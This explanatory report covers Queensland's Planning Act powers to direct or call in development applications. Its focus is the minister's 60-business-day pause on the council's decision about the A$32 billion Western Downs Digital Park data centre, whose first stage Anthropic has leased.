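# Queensland's call-in powers and the pause on the Anthropic-anchored Western Downs data centre

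## The Western Downs project and where its approvals stood in November 2026

On 27 November 2026 Jarrod Bleijie, Deputy Premier and planning minister of Queensland, Australia, directed Western Downs Regional Council not to decide a development application for 60 business days. The application is for a data centre campus valued at about A$32 billion. The direction pauses it while Bleijie considers a call-in, which would let him decide the application instead of the council.

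The Western Downs Digital Park would be the biggest data centre development in Australia (Howland, 2026, *State tells council to pause decision on Western Downs Digital Park*). Its first stage already has a tenant, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic has no other data centre in Australia.

### The site and the buildings

Zerra DC, a developer based in Singapore, wants to build on 725.5 hectares at 1933 Dalby-Kogan Road. The site is near the small settlement of Kogan, about 37 kilometres north-west of Dalby and 250 kilometres from Brisbane, the state capital. Howland calls the land a cattle feedlot, while Craze (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland's West*, calls it grazing land. The district also produces gas and electricity, which is much of the reason Zerra chose it. According to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW,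 AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026), the project is meant to move AI computing away from Sydney and Melbourne to where the power is generated.

The application proposes four data centre buildings of 360 megawatts each, in four stages. Their computers would use a planned total of 1.44 gigawatts, and the maximum demand of the whole site would be higher. The 163 data centres now operating in Australia have a combined capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts, according to Reuters figures in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026).

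The first phase would include a 36,000-square-metre building, a battery-backed power system and a substation. *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists three more buildings of the same floor area after the first phase. The plans also include backup generators and a 1,500-unit village for workers.

Some coverage of Anthropic's lease, including Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, gives a larger figure of 2.16 gigawatts. That would match six 360-megawatt buildings, but the application before the council covers four. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* describes the four buildings as an initial proposal, so the larger figure may reflect a later expansion.

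The project is usually valued at A$32 billion, rounded from the A$31.9 billion that Real Estate Source gives. The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026), a story from the news agency AAP, prints "$32 million" in error. Mingtiandi, a property news site, and w.media both put the cost at A$14.5 billion, which is harder to dismiss. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) compared this figure with the higher one and could not reconcile them. The two may count different things, since the computers in an AI data centre can cost more than the buildings, but that is a guess.

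Zerra DC plans to bring the buildings into service in stages from 2027, a tight schedule for a project that still had no development approval in late November 2026.

### The developer, its backers and Anthropic

The formal applicant is WDDP Pty Ltd, a company set up for the project, and Zerra DC is the developer behind it. Macquarie Capital, an arm of the Australian financial group Macquarie, is backing the development. A third partner is Australian Data Centres, which the property group Dexus controls.

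Anthropic's part is narrower than some coverage implies. AAP's account of the deal in September, carried in The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), was that Anthropic had signed a long-term lease, its first in Australia, and that Zerra DC was the developer paying for the building. AAP's 1 December story instead calls the data centre a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic.

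Anthropic's own words fit the lease better than the joint venture. When it announced its Sydney office, before the deal, it wrote that it was exploring extra Australian capacity through "third-party partners" and was in early conversations about longer-term infrastructure. Zerra DC and Anthropic issued a joint statement after the minister's direction, but that does not show that they own the project jointly. On this evidence, Anthropic is probably the anchor tenant, the large first customer whose commitment helps a developer raise money for the rest.

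Even as a tenant, Anthropic would be subject to the planning system. In Queensland, a development approval attaches to the land, and its conditions bind any occupier as well as the owner.

The lease covers only the first stage, and Anthropic's Australian subsidiary still needs clearance from the Foreign Investment Review Board, the federal body that screens foreign purchases and leases, as Voltgrid News noted from Mingtiandi's reporting. The lease also appears to fall well short of the capacity Anthropic wanted. In July the *Australian Financial Review* obtained tender documents in which Anthropic sought more than 1.4 gigawatts of Australian capacity, with at least 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2027, according to w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026). The full campus would almost exactly match the 1.4 gigawatt figure, but if the first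 stage is a single building, it would supply little more than a third of the 1 gigawatt sought by the end of 2027.

The Western Downs deal is easy to confuse with another Anthropic deal that also involves a Macquarie business. On 10 August Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform to develop and own data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Its partners, Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC, intend to start in the United States.

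In a memorandum of understanding with the Australian Government, Anthropic also promised to align its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centre developers. This general statement of policy does not affect whether the campus may lawfully go ahead.

The state government at first publicly supported the project. Premier David Crisafulli announced the Anthropic deal on 16 September and expected the park to open the following year, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). A day later, The Queenslander's *Boom or bust?* (2026) described the state government and the council as keen to press ahead, while local farmers worried about being left behind. The minister issued the direction ten weeks after that.

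### How Queensland normally assesses such an application

Under Queensland's Planning Act 2016, local councils decide most large private development applications. The Act provides for two kinds of assessment. In code assessment, the council measures a proposal against fixed benchmarks and the public has no formal role. In impact assessment, the council starts from the benchmarks in its planning scheme, may weigh any other relevant matter, and must consider public comments. The Western Downs application went out for public comment, which normally indicates impact assessment.

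The process begins when the applicant lodges the application and the council confirms that it is complete. The applicant then sends copies to the referral agencies, which have a legal interest in particular aspects of a development, such as its effect on a state road or the clearing of native vegetation. Most state referrals go to one office, the State Assessment and Referral Agency. The council and the agencies can ask the applicant for more information. Depending on its powers over the matter, a referral agency can offer advice, require the council to impose conditions, or direct it to refuse the application. The state therefore has some control even when the council decides, but only over matters referred to it by law.

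The next stage is public notification, in which the applicant must publish a notice, put up a sign on the land and write to the neighbouring owners. Anyone may make a submission during a set period, normally at least 15 business days, and a person whose submission meets the formal requirements becomes a submitter. The council must take submissions into account, but no number of objections obliges it to refuse the application.

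The council can then approve all or part of the development, with or without conditions, or refuse it. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reports the mayor as saying that there is no deadline for this decision. This is truer in practice than under the state's procedural rules, which give a council 35 business days for the decision stage unless the applicant agrees to extend it. If the time runs out on an impact-assessable application, the development is not approved by default, but the applicant can go to court as if the council had refused it.

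An applicant can appeal to the Planning and Environment Court against a refusal or conditions, and a submitter can appeal against an approval. These are merits appeals, so the court hears the case afresh and decides for itself whether the development should go ahead, instead of only checking whether the council acted lawfully. This right of appeal is a major reason for a project's opponents to make a formal submission.

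Queensland has faster or more centralised routes for some major projects, but these have been of little use to data centres. The Coordinator-General, a state official with wide powers over large developments, can declare a "coordinated project" and run a single assessment across the agencies. When the law firm Gadens wrote *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland*, no data centre had received that status, and the criteria did not specifically address digital infrastructure. In 2026 the state parliament created another category, the "State strategic project", but barred data centres from it, according to Gadens' *Queensland passes landmark critical minerals and state strategic projects legislation*. That left a regional council to assess a A$32 billion campus under much the same procedure as a shopping centre or a quarry.

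### What the federal government cleared

Australian projects can also need approval under a national law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act. A developer refers its project to the federal regulator, which first decides only whether the project is a "controlled action", meaning one likely to have a significant impact on something the Act protects. If it is, the project needs a full assessment and federal approval before it can proceed; otherwise, the Act requires neither.

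The referral for the Western Downs campus began on 28 September. The National Environmental Protection Agency decided that the campus was not a controlled action, finding it "unlikely to have a significant impact on matters of national environmental significance". Sean dates the decision to 25 November, about 58 days after the referral began by Sean's count. Voltgrid News, relying on Mingtiandi's reading of the official notice, gives 24 November.

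The agency decided that the project did not need federal approval, so it never carried out the full assessment that would have come before one. Several news reports, including *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval* (Howland, 2026), overstated this decision by calling it an environmental approval.

The test is also narrow, because the Act protects only a fixed list of matters, including threatened species and listed wetlands. A project's greenhouse gas emissions are not on the list, and the Act's protection for water resources applies only to coal mining and unconventional gas. Voltgrid News, again citing Mingtiandi, reported that the referral did not address the campus's power demand, water use or emissions. A finding of no significant impact on protected species and places is therefore weak evidence about the issues that most worry people in the district. The minister's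 direction cited electricity supply and water security, neither of which the federal decision had addressed.

Nor did the finding bind anyone in Queensland. The council had to apply state planning law to the application whatever the federal agency decided.

### The steps up to 26 November 2026

The main dates, all in 2026, run as follows. The council and federal referral dates come from Sean's account, which draws on public registers.

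- **16 August:** Western Downs Regional Council receives the development application.
- **16 September:** The Premier announces Anthropic's lease of the first stage. Dexus issues a market notice the same day, Dexus' *Australian Data Centres* (2026).
- **28 September:** The federal environmental referral begins.
- **11 November:** Public submissions to the council close. Roughly 600 people and groups have written in, nearly all of them objecting or asking for a delay, by the count in EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026).
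- **24 or 25 November:** The National Environmental Protection Agency decides that the project needs no federal assessment.
- **26 November:** The council is still assessing the application, 102 days after receiving it. State approval and the foreign investment clearance for Anthropic's lease are also outstanding.

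## How a Queensland minister can pause or take over a development application

Queensland's planning minister can intervene in a development application by giving a direction or by calling the application in. A direction orders the council, or other body handling the application, to do something or to hold off doing it. A call-in transfers the decision from that body to the minister. News coverage often uses "call-in" for both, but they follow different procedures and leave the developer and objectors with different rights. If the minister directs a council not to decide an application and then takes no further action, the council resumes from the same point when the pause ends.

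Both powers come from Chapter 3, Part 6 (sections 90 to 106) of the Queensland Government's *Planning Act 2016* (2016). They apply to development applications and to later applications to change, extend or cancel an approval. These sections seem to have changed very little since the authorised reprint of November 2024. The Queensland Government's unofficial reprint of May 2025 shows that the bill that amended the Act in 2025 proposed only one extra cross-reference in them, and the planning regulation current in August 2026 still uses the same section number for the direction not to decide.

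### The state interest test

The main limit on the minister is section 91, which allows the use of a Part 6 power only if the matter "involves, or is likely to involve, a State interest".

The Act's dictionary sets a low bar for a state interest. The term covers any interest that "the Minister considers" affects an economic or environmental interest of Queensland or any part of it, or the achievement of the Act's purpose. The test depends on the minister's opinion, and an effect on a single district can be enough. An A$32 billion project that would draw heavily on the electricity system easily meets the economic part of the definition, whether or not the minister likes the project.

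The reference to the Act's purpose widens the test further. That purpose is to set up an efficient, transparent and accountable planning system that helps achieve "ecological sustainability". According to EDO NQ's *An alternative way to challenge development*, a factsheet from an environmental law centre in north Queensland, the phrase covers the protection of natural systems, economic development, and the cultural, physical and social wellbeing of communities. Almost any large development would affect at least one of these. The minister can also intervene because of how the planning system itself is working. In January 2025, the minister paused three wind farm applications to consider which assessment rules should apply to them, according to the Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices*.

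EDO NQ suggests the State Planning Policy and the regional plans as guides to what counts as a state interest. These documents set out the state's planning priorities, so they help predict what a minister will cite, but the definition of a state interest does not limit the minister to them.

In Part 6, "the minister" also includes the minister who administers the State Development and Public Works Organisation Act, which sets out the Coordinator-General's powers. In some governments, two people could therefore hold the power, but in 2026 Bleijie held both the planning and state development portfolios.

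### What a direction can order

A direction is a written order. If a council is already handling the application, the minister makes the direction by publishing a notice in the state's official gazette. The minister must also send copies to the council, the applicant and any referral agencies outside the minister's own department. Submitters do not get a copy, so they must learn of it from the gazette, the council or the news.

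The minister need not consult anyone first. Under section 92, the minister also need not consider any material that people send in about a direction, so a minister could lawfully pause an application without reading any objections to it or hearing from the developer. The direction must still give the minister's reasons and identify the state interest behind it. The council must comply, and if it does not, the minister may take that into account when using another power under Part 6.

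Under section 95(1), the minister can direct a decision-maker with an undecided application to:

- carry out one of its functions within a stated reasonable period
- not decide the application for a stated period of at least 20 business days
- decide the application within a stated period of at least 20 business days
- impose particular conditions on any approval it gives, or give a preliminary approval for all or part of the application
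- impose or amend particular conditions, where the application is to change an existing approval.

A preliminary approval accepts a development in principle but does not allow the work to start. Ordering a council to give one is the closest the minister can come to dictating its decision. The list does not include a power to order a full approval or a refusal, so a minister who wants to decide the outcome generally has to call the application in.

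Instead of taking over the Western Downs application, a minister worried about water could direct the council to attach a particular water condition to any approval. The council would still decide whether to approve the campus, and the usual rights of appeal would remain.

The minister can also give directions to referral agencies under sections 98 to 100. If the minister thinks an agency has not assessed an application adequately, the minister can direct it to reissue its response to reflect an adequate assessment. The council must not decide the application until the agency has complied. Since some agencies can require a council to refuse an application, the minister might be able to bring about a refusal indirectly, but would first have to find the agency's assessment inadequate.

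The remaining directions matter less here. Section 94 lets the minister ask for copies of all future applications of a certain type, as the minister did in 2021 for some proposals on industrial land in Brisbane. Section 96 concerns lists of private assessors that applicants can choose in place of the usual decision-maker.

### How a direction not to decide works

The stated period must be at least 20 business days, which is four ordinary working weeks. Section 95 sets no maximum. The 60 business days in the Western Downs direction are three times the minimum. Weekends, public holidays and the days between 26 December and 1 January are not business days, so a pause that spans Christmas takes longer on the calendar.

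Under section 95(4), a direction not to decide an application stops the whole process for administering it, not just the final vote, on the day the minister gives the direction. If an information request or a referral is under way, the time for that step also stops running. The developer can still carry on with its own studies.

During the minister's pause, the council's 35 business days for the decision stage should not run, so the developer cannot use the pause as a reason to take the council to court for failing to decide.

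The process restarts the day after the stated period ends, or the day after the minister calls in the application or gives another direction, if that happens sooner. It continues from where it stopped, so the council does not have to repeat public notification or anything else it finished before the pause.

The minister must also report to parliament after giving the direction. Under section 97, the report must explain the direction and the matters the minister considered, and include a copy of the direction. The minister must table it in the Legislative Assembly, Queensland's only house of parliament, within 14 sitting days (days on which parliament meets), which can span several months. The section gives parliament no power to approve or cancel the direction.

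### The deadline for a call-in

Under section 95(2), a direction not to decide an application must state that the minister may call it in, or give a further direction, within the stated period. Because this statement is compulsory, it is not evidence that the minister has decided to call in the application.

Under the same subsection, the minister "may not call in the application after the stated period ends". This deadline is tighter than it first appears, because within that period the minister must give notice of the proposal, wait for comments, consider them and then give the call-in notice.

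The minimum time for comments is five business days. With a stated period of 60 business days, the minister would have to give the proposed call-in notice by about the 54th business day, to allow five days for comments and leave the 60th for the call-in. A minister would want to start earlier, since one day is very little time to consider comments on a project that has already drawn about 600 submissions. *Crisafulli Government to issue proposed call-in notice for Reedy Creek Quarry* (Bleijie, February 2026) announced a comment period of ten business days. The same period here would move the last workable date back to about the 49th day.

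A direction not to decide also limits when the minister can call in an application. Without one, the minister can wait until the council has decided the application and then call it in. If the application has submitters, the minister can give the proposed call-in notice up to 50 business days after the council gives the applicant its decision, and sometimes later if someone appeals. On the plain wording of section 95(2), a minister who has directed a council not to decide loses that option once the stated period ends. If the pause on the Western Downs application simply ran out and the council then approved the campus, the minister could not call it in.

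A second pause might avoid this result, but no provision in Part 6 settles whether it would. The Act allows "a further direction" within the stated period and does not limit what kind. A second direction not to decide would have its own stated period, and would have to state that the minister may call in the application during that period. This suggests that the minister can renew the chance to call in the application. But the ban on a late call-in could also be read as taking effect when the first period ends, whatever the minister has done since.

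The deadline applies only to call-ins. If the application remained undecided after the stated period, the minister could still direct the council to decide it by a certain date or to impose particular conditions.

### How a call-in begins

To start a call-in, the minister must send a proposed call-in notice to the decision-maker, the applicant, the referral agencies outside the minister's department and every submitter the minister knows about. The notice must give the reasons for the proposed call-in and the point from which the process would restart. If the council has not yet decided the application, the notice must also state whether the minister intends to have the council do some or all of the assessment.

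Anyone who receives the notice can comment in writing during the representation period. Under section 50 of the Queensland Government's *Planning Regulation 2017* (2017), the notice sets the length of this period, which must be at least five business days. The minister must consider the comments before deciding whether to call in the application. The clearest procedural difference from a direction is that the minister can give a direction without hearing from anyone. A week is a short time for a farmer or a small community group to respond to a proposal that would remove their right of appeal.

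The notice halts the council's process, unless a direction has already halted it. If the council has already approved the development, the approval has no effect from the day the applicant receives the notice until the minister decides whether to go ahead with the call-in.

The minister has 20 business days after the representation period ends to give a call-in notice. A minister who decides against a call-in must, within the same 20 days, tell everyone who received the proposal, and the council's process resumes from where it stopped. If the minister does neither, the process restarts automatically 25 business days after the representation period ends.

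These rules are hard to reconcile with a direction not to decide. If the minister gave a proposed call-in notice on the last day of the stated period, section 95 would bar the call-in and restart the process the next day, but the regulation would keep the process stopped until the minister dropped the proposal or the 25 business days had passed. An Act normally prevails over a regulation made under it, so the earlier restart is probably correct. A careful minister would avoid the problem by giving the notice earlier.

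The call-in notice goes to a slightly smaller group because only the principal submitter for each submission, usually the person named first, receives it. A submission with 50 signatures therefore results in one notice. The notice must identify the state interest and give the reasons for the call-in.

According to EDO NQ, there is no official process for residents to have an application called in. Residents, the council or the developer can ask the minister in writing to call one in, but the minister has no duty to act on the request.

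### How the minister decides a called-in application

The minister chooses the "restarting point", the stage from which the assessment resumes, and may consider anything relevant in choosing it. EDO NQ's description of the assessment as effectively starting again is true only if the minister picks an early stage. For an application that has finished public notification, the minister could restart at the decision stage and rely on the submissions the council has already received, or go back further and ask for new information or another round of public comment.

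If the council had not decided the application before the call-in, the minister can direct it to assess all or part of the application and can then base the decision on that assessment. Either way, the council must give the minister all reasonable help, including the material it holds on the application.

The minister has far more freedom in deciding a called-in application than the council would have had. Section 105 removes the usual duties to apply the planning scheme's benchmarks and take account of submissions, and lets the minister consider anything the minister considers relevant. The minister does not have to consider a referral agency's response, even one that would have bound the council.

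A minister could approve a project that conflicts with the local planning scheme, or refuse one that complies with it. A minister can also change a project. EDO NQ's factsheet describes a nine-storey proposal at Bargara, on the Queensland coast, that the minister called in and approved at a maximum of six storeys, with design conditions to protect nesting turtles.

The minister has 30 business days to decide, starting after the last "procedural event", such as a reply to an information request, a referral agency's response or submissions. The minister can extend this to 50 business days by giving notice before the 30 days end. The length of a call-in therefore depends heavily on the point from which the process restarts.

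If the minister restarted the process at the decision stage, with no other steps left, the decision could take up to 55 business days from the proposed call-in notice: five for the representation period, up to 20 before the call-in notice and up to 30 for the decision. An extension would bring the total to 75. A longer representation period would add to either total, and another round of public notification would normally add at least 15 business days for submissions alone.

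It is less clear what happens if the minister misses the deadline. Section 105 rules out a deemed approval, which takes effect when a decision-maker runs out of time. Under the Act's dictionary, a failure to decide a development application in time counts as a refusal in most other cases, so the developer would probably receive a deemed refusal. The developer could not appeal against that refusal as it could against a council's.

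The minister's decision notice must state the matters the minister considered. As with a direction, the minister must table a report in parliament within 14 sitting days, but here the period runs from the decision notice.

### What a call-in does to existing decisions and appeals

When the minister gives the council a call-in notice, any decision the council has already made on the application stops having effect. Any appeal against that decision also ends, even if the court has begun to hear it. For an application that is still undecided, as the Western Downs one was in November 2026, the notice's effect on future appeals matters more.

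Schedule 1 of the Act gives applicants and submitters rights of appeal to the Planning and Environment Court, except for an "excluded application". That term covers an application to the extent that the minister decides it after a call-in. The developer therefore cannot bring a merits appeal against a refusal or a condition, and submitters cannot bring one against an approval.

When the minister calls in an application, both the developer and objectors lose the right to appeal on the merits, though the loss is not always equal. How each side sees a call-in depends largely on what it expects the minister to do. A developer that expects approval may value a decision that objectors cannot challenge on the merits more than its own right of appeal. Objectors who expect the council to approve the project might prefer that the minister decide, but they give up a hearing before an independent judge.

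The exclusion of appeals applies only to what the minister decides. If the minister decides one part of an application and sends the rest back to the council, the normal appeal rights still apply to the council's part. The exclusion also covers later changes. If the developer applies to the minister to change an approval the minister gave, nobody can appeal against the decision on that change. This could matter for the campus, which its developer plans to build in four stages and may want to expand.

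The council keeps a few powers, including charging the developer for public infrastructure such as roads and water pipes. It does not automatically enforce the conditions of the approval. The head of the state planning department nominates who does that.

A direction not to decide has none of these effects on appeals. If the minister lets the pause end and the council decides the application, the developer and the submitters can appeal as usual.

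### What a court can still review

Courts can review the use of either power, but only on narrow grounds. Section 231 of the Planning Act makes decisions under the Act "final and conclusive" unless the Supreme Court, the state's highest trial court, finds a jurisdictional error, which is a mistake serious enough to put a decision outside the decision-maker's legal power. This exception reflects the High Court of Australia's 2010 ruling in *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* that, under the Constitution, a state parliament cannot stop its Supreme Court from reviewing such errors.

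A breach of procedure would be the most promising ground for challenging a call-in. A court would probably find a jurisdictional error if the minister called in an application without first giving a proposed call-in notice, refused to consider the comments, or acted after the stated period had ended. These steps are conditions on the power, and a court can use documents and dates to check whether the minister followed them.

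A challenge to the state interest would be much harder. Because the definition depends on the minister's opinion, a challenger could not win just by showing that the project was a purely local matter. But Australian courts require such an opinion to be genuine, based on a correct understanding of the law, and one that a reasonable person could hold. A minister should have little trouble meeting that standard for a campus of this size and power demand.

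Judicial review also offers less than a merits appeal. The Supreme Court would not decide whether the district has enough water or whether the campus is in the right place. If it found an error, it would normally set the decision aside, and the minister could then decide again using the correct procedure, possibly with the same result.

A person who would otherwise have been able to seek judicial review can also ask for a written statement of reasons. This can help even someone who never goes to court, because the notice of a direction or call-in may give only brief reasons.

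### Direction and call-in compared

| | Direction not to decide | Call-in |
|---|---|---|
| **Main provisions** | Sections 92, 93, 95 and 97 | Sections 102 to 106 |
| **State interest** | Necessary | Necessary |
| **Consultation first** | None | At least 5 business days for written comments, which the minister must consider |
| **Who decides the application** | The council, unless the minister takes a further step | The minister |
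| **Time limits** | At least 20 business days, with no stated maximum | Call-in notice within 20 business days after the representation period; decision within 30 business days after the last procedural step, or 50 with an extension |
| **Effect on the process** | Stops it, then restarts it where it left off | Restarts it from a point the minister chooses |
| **Basis for the decision** | The usual planning rules | Anything the minister considers relevant |
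| **Merits appeals** | Still available once the council decides | Not available; any existing appeal ends |
| **Supreme Court review** | Jurisdictional error only | Jurisdictional error only |
| **Report to parliament** | Within 14 sitting days after the direction | Within 14 sitting days after notice of the decision |

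## What the direction of 27 November 2026 says

Jarrod Bleijie gave the direction in an extraordinary issue of the Queensland Government Gazette (No. 72 of 27 November 2026). The direction orders Western Downs Regional Council not to decide the Western Downs Digital Park application for 60 business days. The wording of the notice comes from AAP's report in The Queenslander, which quotes and links to it. The length of the pause comes from Howland and from a Reuters report that Constantin summarises.

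None of these accounts gives the section of the Planning Act that Bleijie used. It is almost certainly section 95, which he cited when he paused three wind farm applications in January 2025 (Queensland Government Gazette, *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016*, 2025).

### The reasons in the notice

The Queenslander reports that the pause is to allow further assessment of the project's economic and environmental impact against the "state interest". This matches the economic and environmental part of the Act's definition of that term. AAP does not report whether Bleijie also relied on the other part, the interest in achieving the Act's purpose. He relied on both parts for the wind farms.

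It is hard to tell what assessing a project "against" a state interest involves, because a state interest is a ground for the minister to step in, not a standard a project can pass or fail. In the wind farm direction, Bleijie linked state interests to the State Planning Policy and the regional plans. From the policy, he cited a safe, reliable and affordable energy supply, the protection of biodiversity, and support for community needs. One of the plans he cited, the Darling Downs Regional Plan 2013, also covers Kogan. The state may well use the same documents to assess the data centre campus, although AAP does not mention them.

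Bleijie also called the campus "a complex and significant project" because of its potential social, economic and environmental impacts, including on electricity supply and water security. In AAP's account, electricity and water are the only concerns specific to this type of development. Effects on either can extend well beyond one council's area, which helps to justify state intervention.

Constantin attributes the phrase "a complex and significant project" to the joint statement from Anthropic and the developer. The phrase is more likely to be Bleijie's, since he used nearly the same words about the wind farms, though the companies may have repeated it from the notice.

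AAP's story is short and probably omits some of the reasons. The wind farm direction had eleven.

The story also links the pause to local opposition, in a picture caption that reads "community concern has prompted the review". That is plausible, because Bleijie acted 16 days after public submissions closed, and nearly all of them opposed the project or asked for a delay. But the reasons AAP reports from the notice don't include opposition, and the closest is social impacts. A minister can have a political motive for a pause without giving it as a legal reason, but the evidence for that motive here is mostly the timing.

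### The minister's public statement

Unlike the notice, Bleijie's statement to the media concerned data centres in general. The Queenslander reports that he said Queensland was "open for business" and wanted the investment and jobs that data centres bring. He added that the government was making sure data centres were "not in people's backyards", helped to lower power prices, and protected the state's "water and data sovereignty". Data sovereignty usually means a country's control over data about its own people and institutions.

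The statement and the reported reasons overlap on water but only partly on electricity, where the notice refers to supply and the statement refers to prices. A region could have enough electricity for a data centre and still see prices rise because of the extra demand. The statement also mentions data sovereignty and people's backyards, but AAP's account of the notice does not. If someone challenged the direction in court, the judge would start from the reasons in the notice, so these parts of the statement are better evidence of the government's policy than of its legal grounds.

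According to Constantin's summary of the Reuters report, the pause is also meant to give the state time to finish its data centre framework. The summary does not attribute this purpose to the notice or to Bleijie, and AAP does not list it among the reasons. It may be the main practical purpose of the pause without being a formal reason for it.

### Common errors in the coverage

Bleijie has not called in the application. The council still has it, and the appeal rights remain. The energy news site Renew Economy's summary of Stafford's *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash* (2026) called Bleijie Queensland's "call-in czar", which a reader could easily take to mean that he had used his call-in power.

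Howland more accurately describes the step as a pause "while the state considers calling it in", though even this may overstate what is known about Bleijie's intentions. The notice has to mention a possible call-in, as the wind farm direction did. Bleijie does not mention one in his reported comments on the Western Downs pause. He has kept the option open, but the coverage contains no direct evidence of how seriously he is considering it.

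The Queenslander's second error is the length of the pause, which it calls a "60-day freeze" and a "two-month stay". The pause is 60 business days, so it runs from 27 November until about the beginning of March 2027. Sixty calendar days would end on 26 January, about five weeks earlier. That difference is noticeable for a developer that plans to bring its first building into service in 2027.

The word "freeze" can also mislead, because the direction binds the council, not the developer. Zerra DC can continue to design the campus and negotiate with suppliers.

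### What further assessment the direction requires

Bleijie does not appear to have ordered a new impact assessment. The coverage does not mention a new study, an assessor or a list of questions for the developer. On this evidence, the direction only gives the state time to consider the project.

The coverage is not conclusive, because the notice may contain details that reporters left out. But they would probably have mentioned a compulsory new study of a A$32 billion project. Section 95 also gives the minister no power to commission a study, which suggests that the notice does not require one.

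AAP's phrase "further assessed" is therefore confusing, since the formal assessment is on hold during the pause. Bleijie acknowledged this in the wind farm direction, writing that the direction "suspends the assessment of these applications". His promise to keep working with the council on the Western Downs assessment probably refers to informal work, such as sharing technical material or discussing possible conditions.

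The state planning department is the body most likely to do the state's part of this work. It gave Bleijie briefing material before he paused the wind farms. Its advice to a minister differs from a public impact assessment, in which a developer answers set questions and others can comment on the answers. The rules for a direction not to decide do not require the state to consult anyone during the pause, publish its analysis or reach a conclusion before the pause ends.

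The council's mayor, Andrew Smith, welcomed the pause and said the community deserved confidence that "the right questions have been asked". The Queenslander does not report what those questions are or who would put them to the developer. Zerra DC could volunteer more information. In a joint statement, it and Anthropic expressed confidence about continuing to work with the state and the council.

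To make further assessment compulsory, Bleijie would need to take another step, such as a call-in that restarted the process early enough for the state to question the developer about its water sources or demand on the grid. Otherwise, the council would resume with the material it already had, plus anything the developer or the state chose to provide.

### Comparison with the wind farm direction of January 2025

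The details of the earlier direction in this table come from the Queensland Government Gazette.

| | Wind farms, January 2025 | Western Downs, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who received the direction** | The head of the state planning department | Western Downs Regional Council |
| **Applications** | Three wind farms, with 170, 175 and 204 turbines | One data centre campus |
| **Stated period** | Four months | 60 business days, or a little over three months |
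| **Public notification** | Not required | Completed before the direction |
| **Specific concerns** | Land clearing, the number of turbines and the transport of materials | Electricity supply and water security |
| **Purpose of the pause** | To consider which assessment framework should apply | To allow further assessment against the state interest |

In 2025 Bleijie described the wind farms as "complex and significant projects" in relation to their potential social, economic and environmental impacts. The Western Downs notice, as AAP reports it, contains the same description and the same three kinds of impact. The department seems to have reused standard wording.

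The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the state has found a particular problem with the campus. It would fit almost any large development, and the 2025 direction used general language loosely. That direction described the clearing of native vegetation as extensive for all three wind farms, but gave figures of 2,172 hectares for Wongalee, 1,932 for Theodore and only 6.7 for Bungaban. The last figure may be a misprint. The references to electricity and water are better evidence of Bleijie's concerns, although AAP reports no figures or findings to support them.

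A speech by Bleijie is better evidence that he sees the two cases as alike. *Queensland strategic projects bill passes excludes renewables and data centres* (2026), an August article by the law firm Allens, quotes his speech on the bill that barred data centres from becoming State strategic projects. He said the bar would apply while the government developed the right settings for data centres under the Planning Act, "like we did with other renewable energy projects". He was comparing data centres with wind and solar farms three months before the Western Downs direction.

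The comparison is weaker on public participation. One of Bleijie's reasons in 2025 was that the wind farms were code assessed, so their developers did not have to notify the public. That reason did not apply to the Western Downs campus, which had already gone through public notification, giving local people a chance to comment.

The 2026 direction also intervened more in local government than the 2025 one, though Bleijie used the same legal power for both. In 2025 he paused decisions that belonged to the head of his own department, while in 2026 he stopped an elected council from making a decision that the Planning Act had given it.

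In the earlier case, Bleijie ordered his department to decide two of the three wind farm applications before the four months were over, according to the Queensland Government register of ministerial directions. A pause can therefore end without a call-in. But three wind farms under a different kind of assessment are too few, and too unlike a data centre, to show how likely that is here.

### Steps after the direction

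If Bleijie decides to pursue a call-in, his next formal step will be a proposed call-in notice, which is easy to distinguish from a direction. In the Queensland Government's *Proposed Call In Notice Reedy Creek Key Resource Area Project*, about a Gold Coast quarry application, the minister cites section 102(2) of the Act and says he is "proposing to call in and assess and decide" the application. As of 5 December 2026, no news outlet appeared to have reported a similar notice for the Western Downs campus.

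Bleijie must also table a report on the direction in parliament, but news outlets do not appear to have reported that he had done so by 5 December. After the wind farm direction, he tabled the Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly*, which explained what he had considered. The equivalent report on Western Downs should explain more fully what he considered about electricity and water before he stopped the council's decision.

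## The state government's case for waiting until its data centre rules are ready

The case for the pause is that Queensland should finish its planning rules for data centres before anyone decides on the largest one in the country. The government has not set out this case in a single document, so it has to be pieced together from Bleijie's statement about the pause, his speeches in parliament, and Premier David Crisafulli's dispute with the federal government over where data centres should get their electricity.

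### The government's aims

In a statement in The Queenslander, Bleijie listed the aims as investment, jobs, lower power prices, keeping data centres out of "people's backyards", and protecting the state's "water and data sovereignty".

The government has not published a minimum distance from homes, but the Western Downs campus might meet the location aim fairly easily because its site is rural. Neighbours may still feel that it is too close to their homes.

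Lower power prices are a much more ambitious goal than Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's, who has said only that bills must not rise, according to The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026). Crisafulli rejects claims that data centres will push prices up, as Kyabram Free Press' *Premier plays down data centre impact on power prices* reports. He argues that the state can control the energy mix and bring on more power because it owns its generation and networks. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* makes the narrower claim that the state owns "much of the heavy infrastructure". Ownership gives Queensland unusual influence over supply, but new power stations take years to build and someone has to pay for them.

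Data sovereignty is the vaguest aim. A planning approval controls land and buildings, and none of the reported rules covers who can access the data inside. An American tenant such as Anthropic would also remain subject to American law. Michael Berkman, a Greens state MP, called the term a "buzzword" that Crisafulli was using to justify powering data centres with coal and gas (Berkman (2026), in *Speech on AI data centres*).

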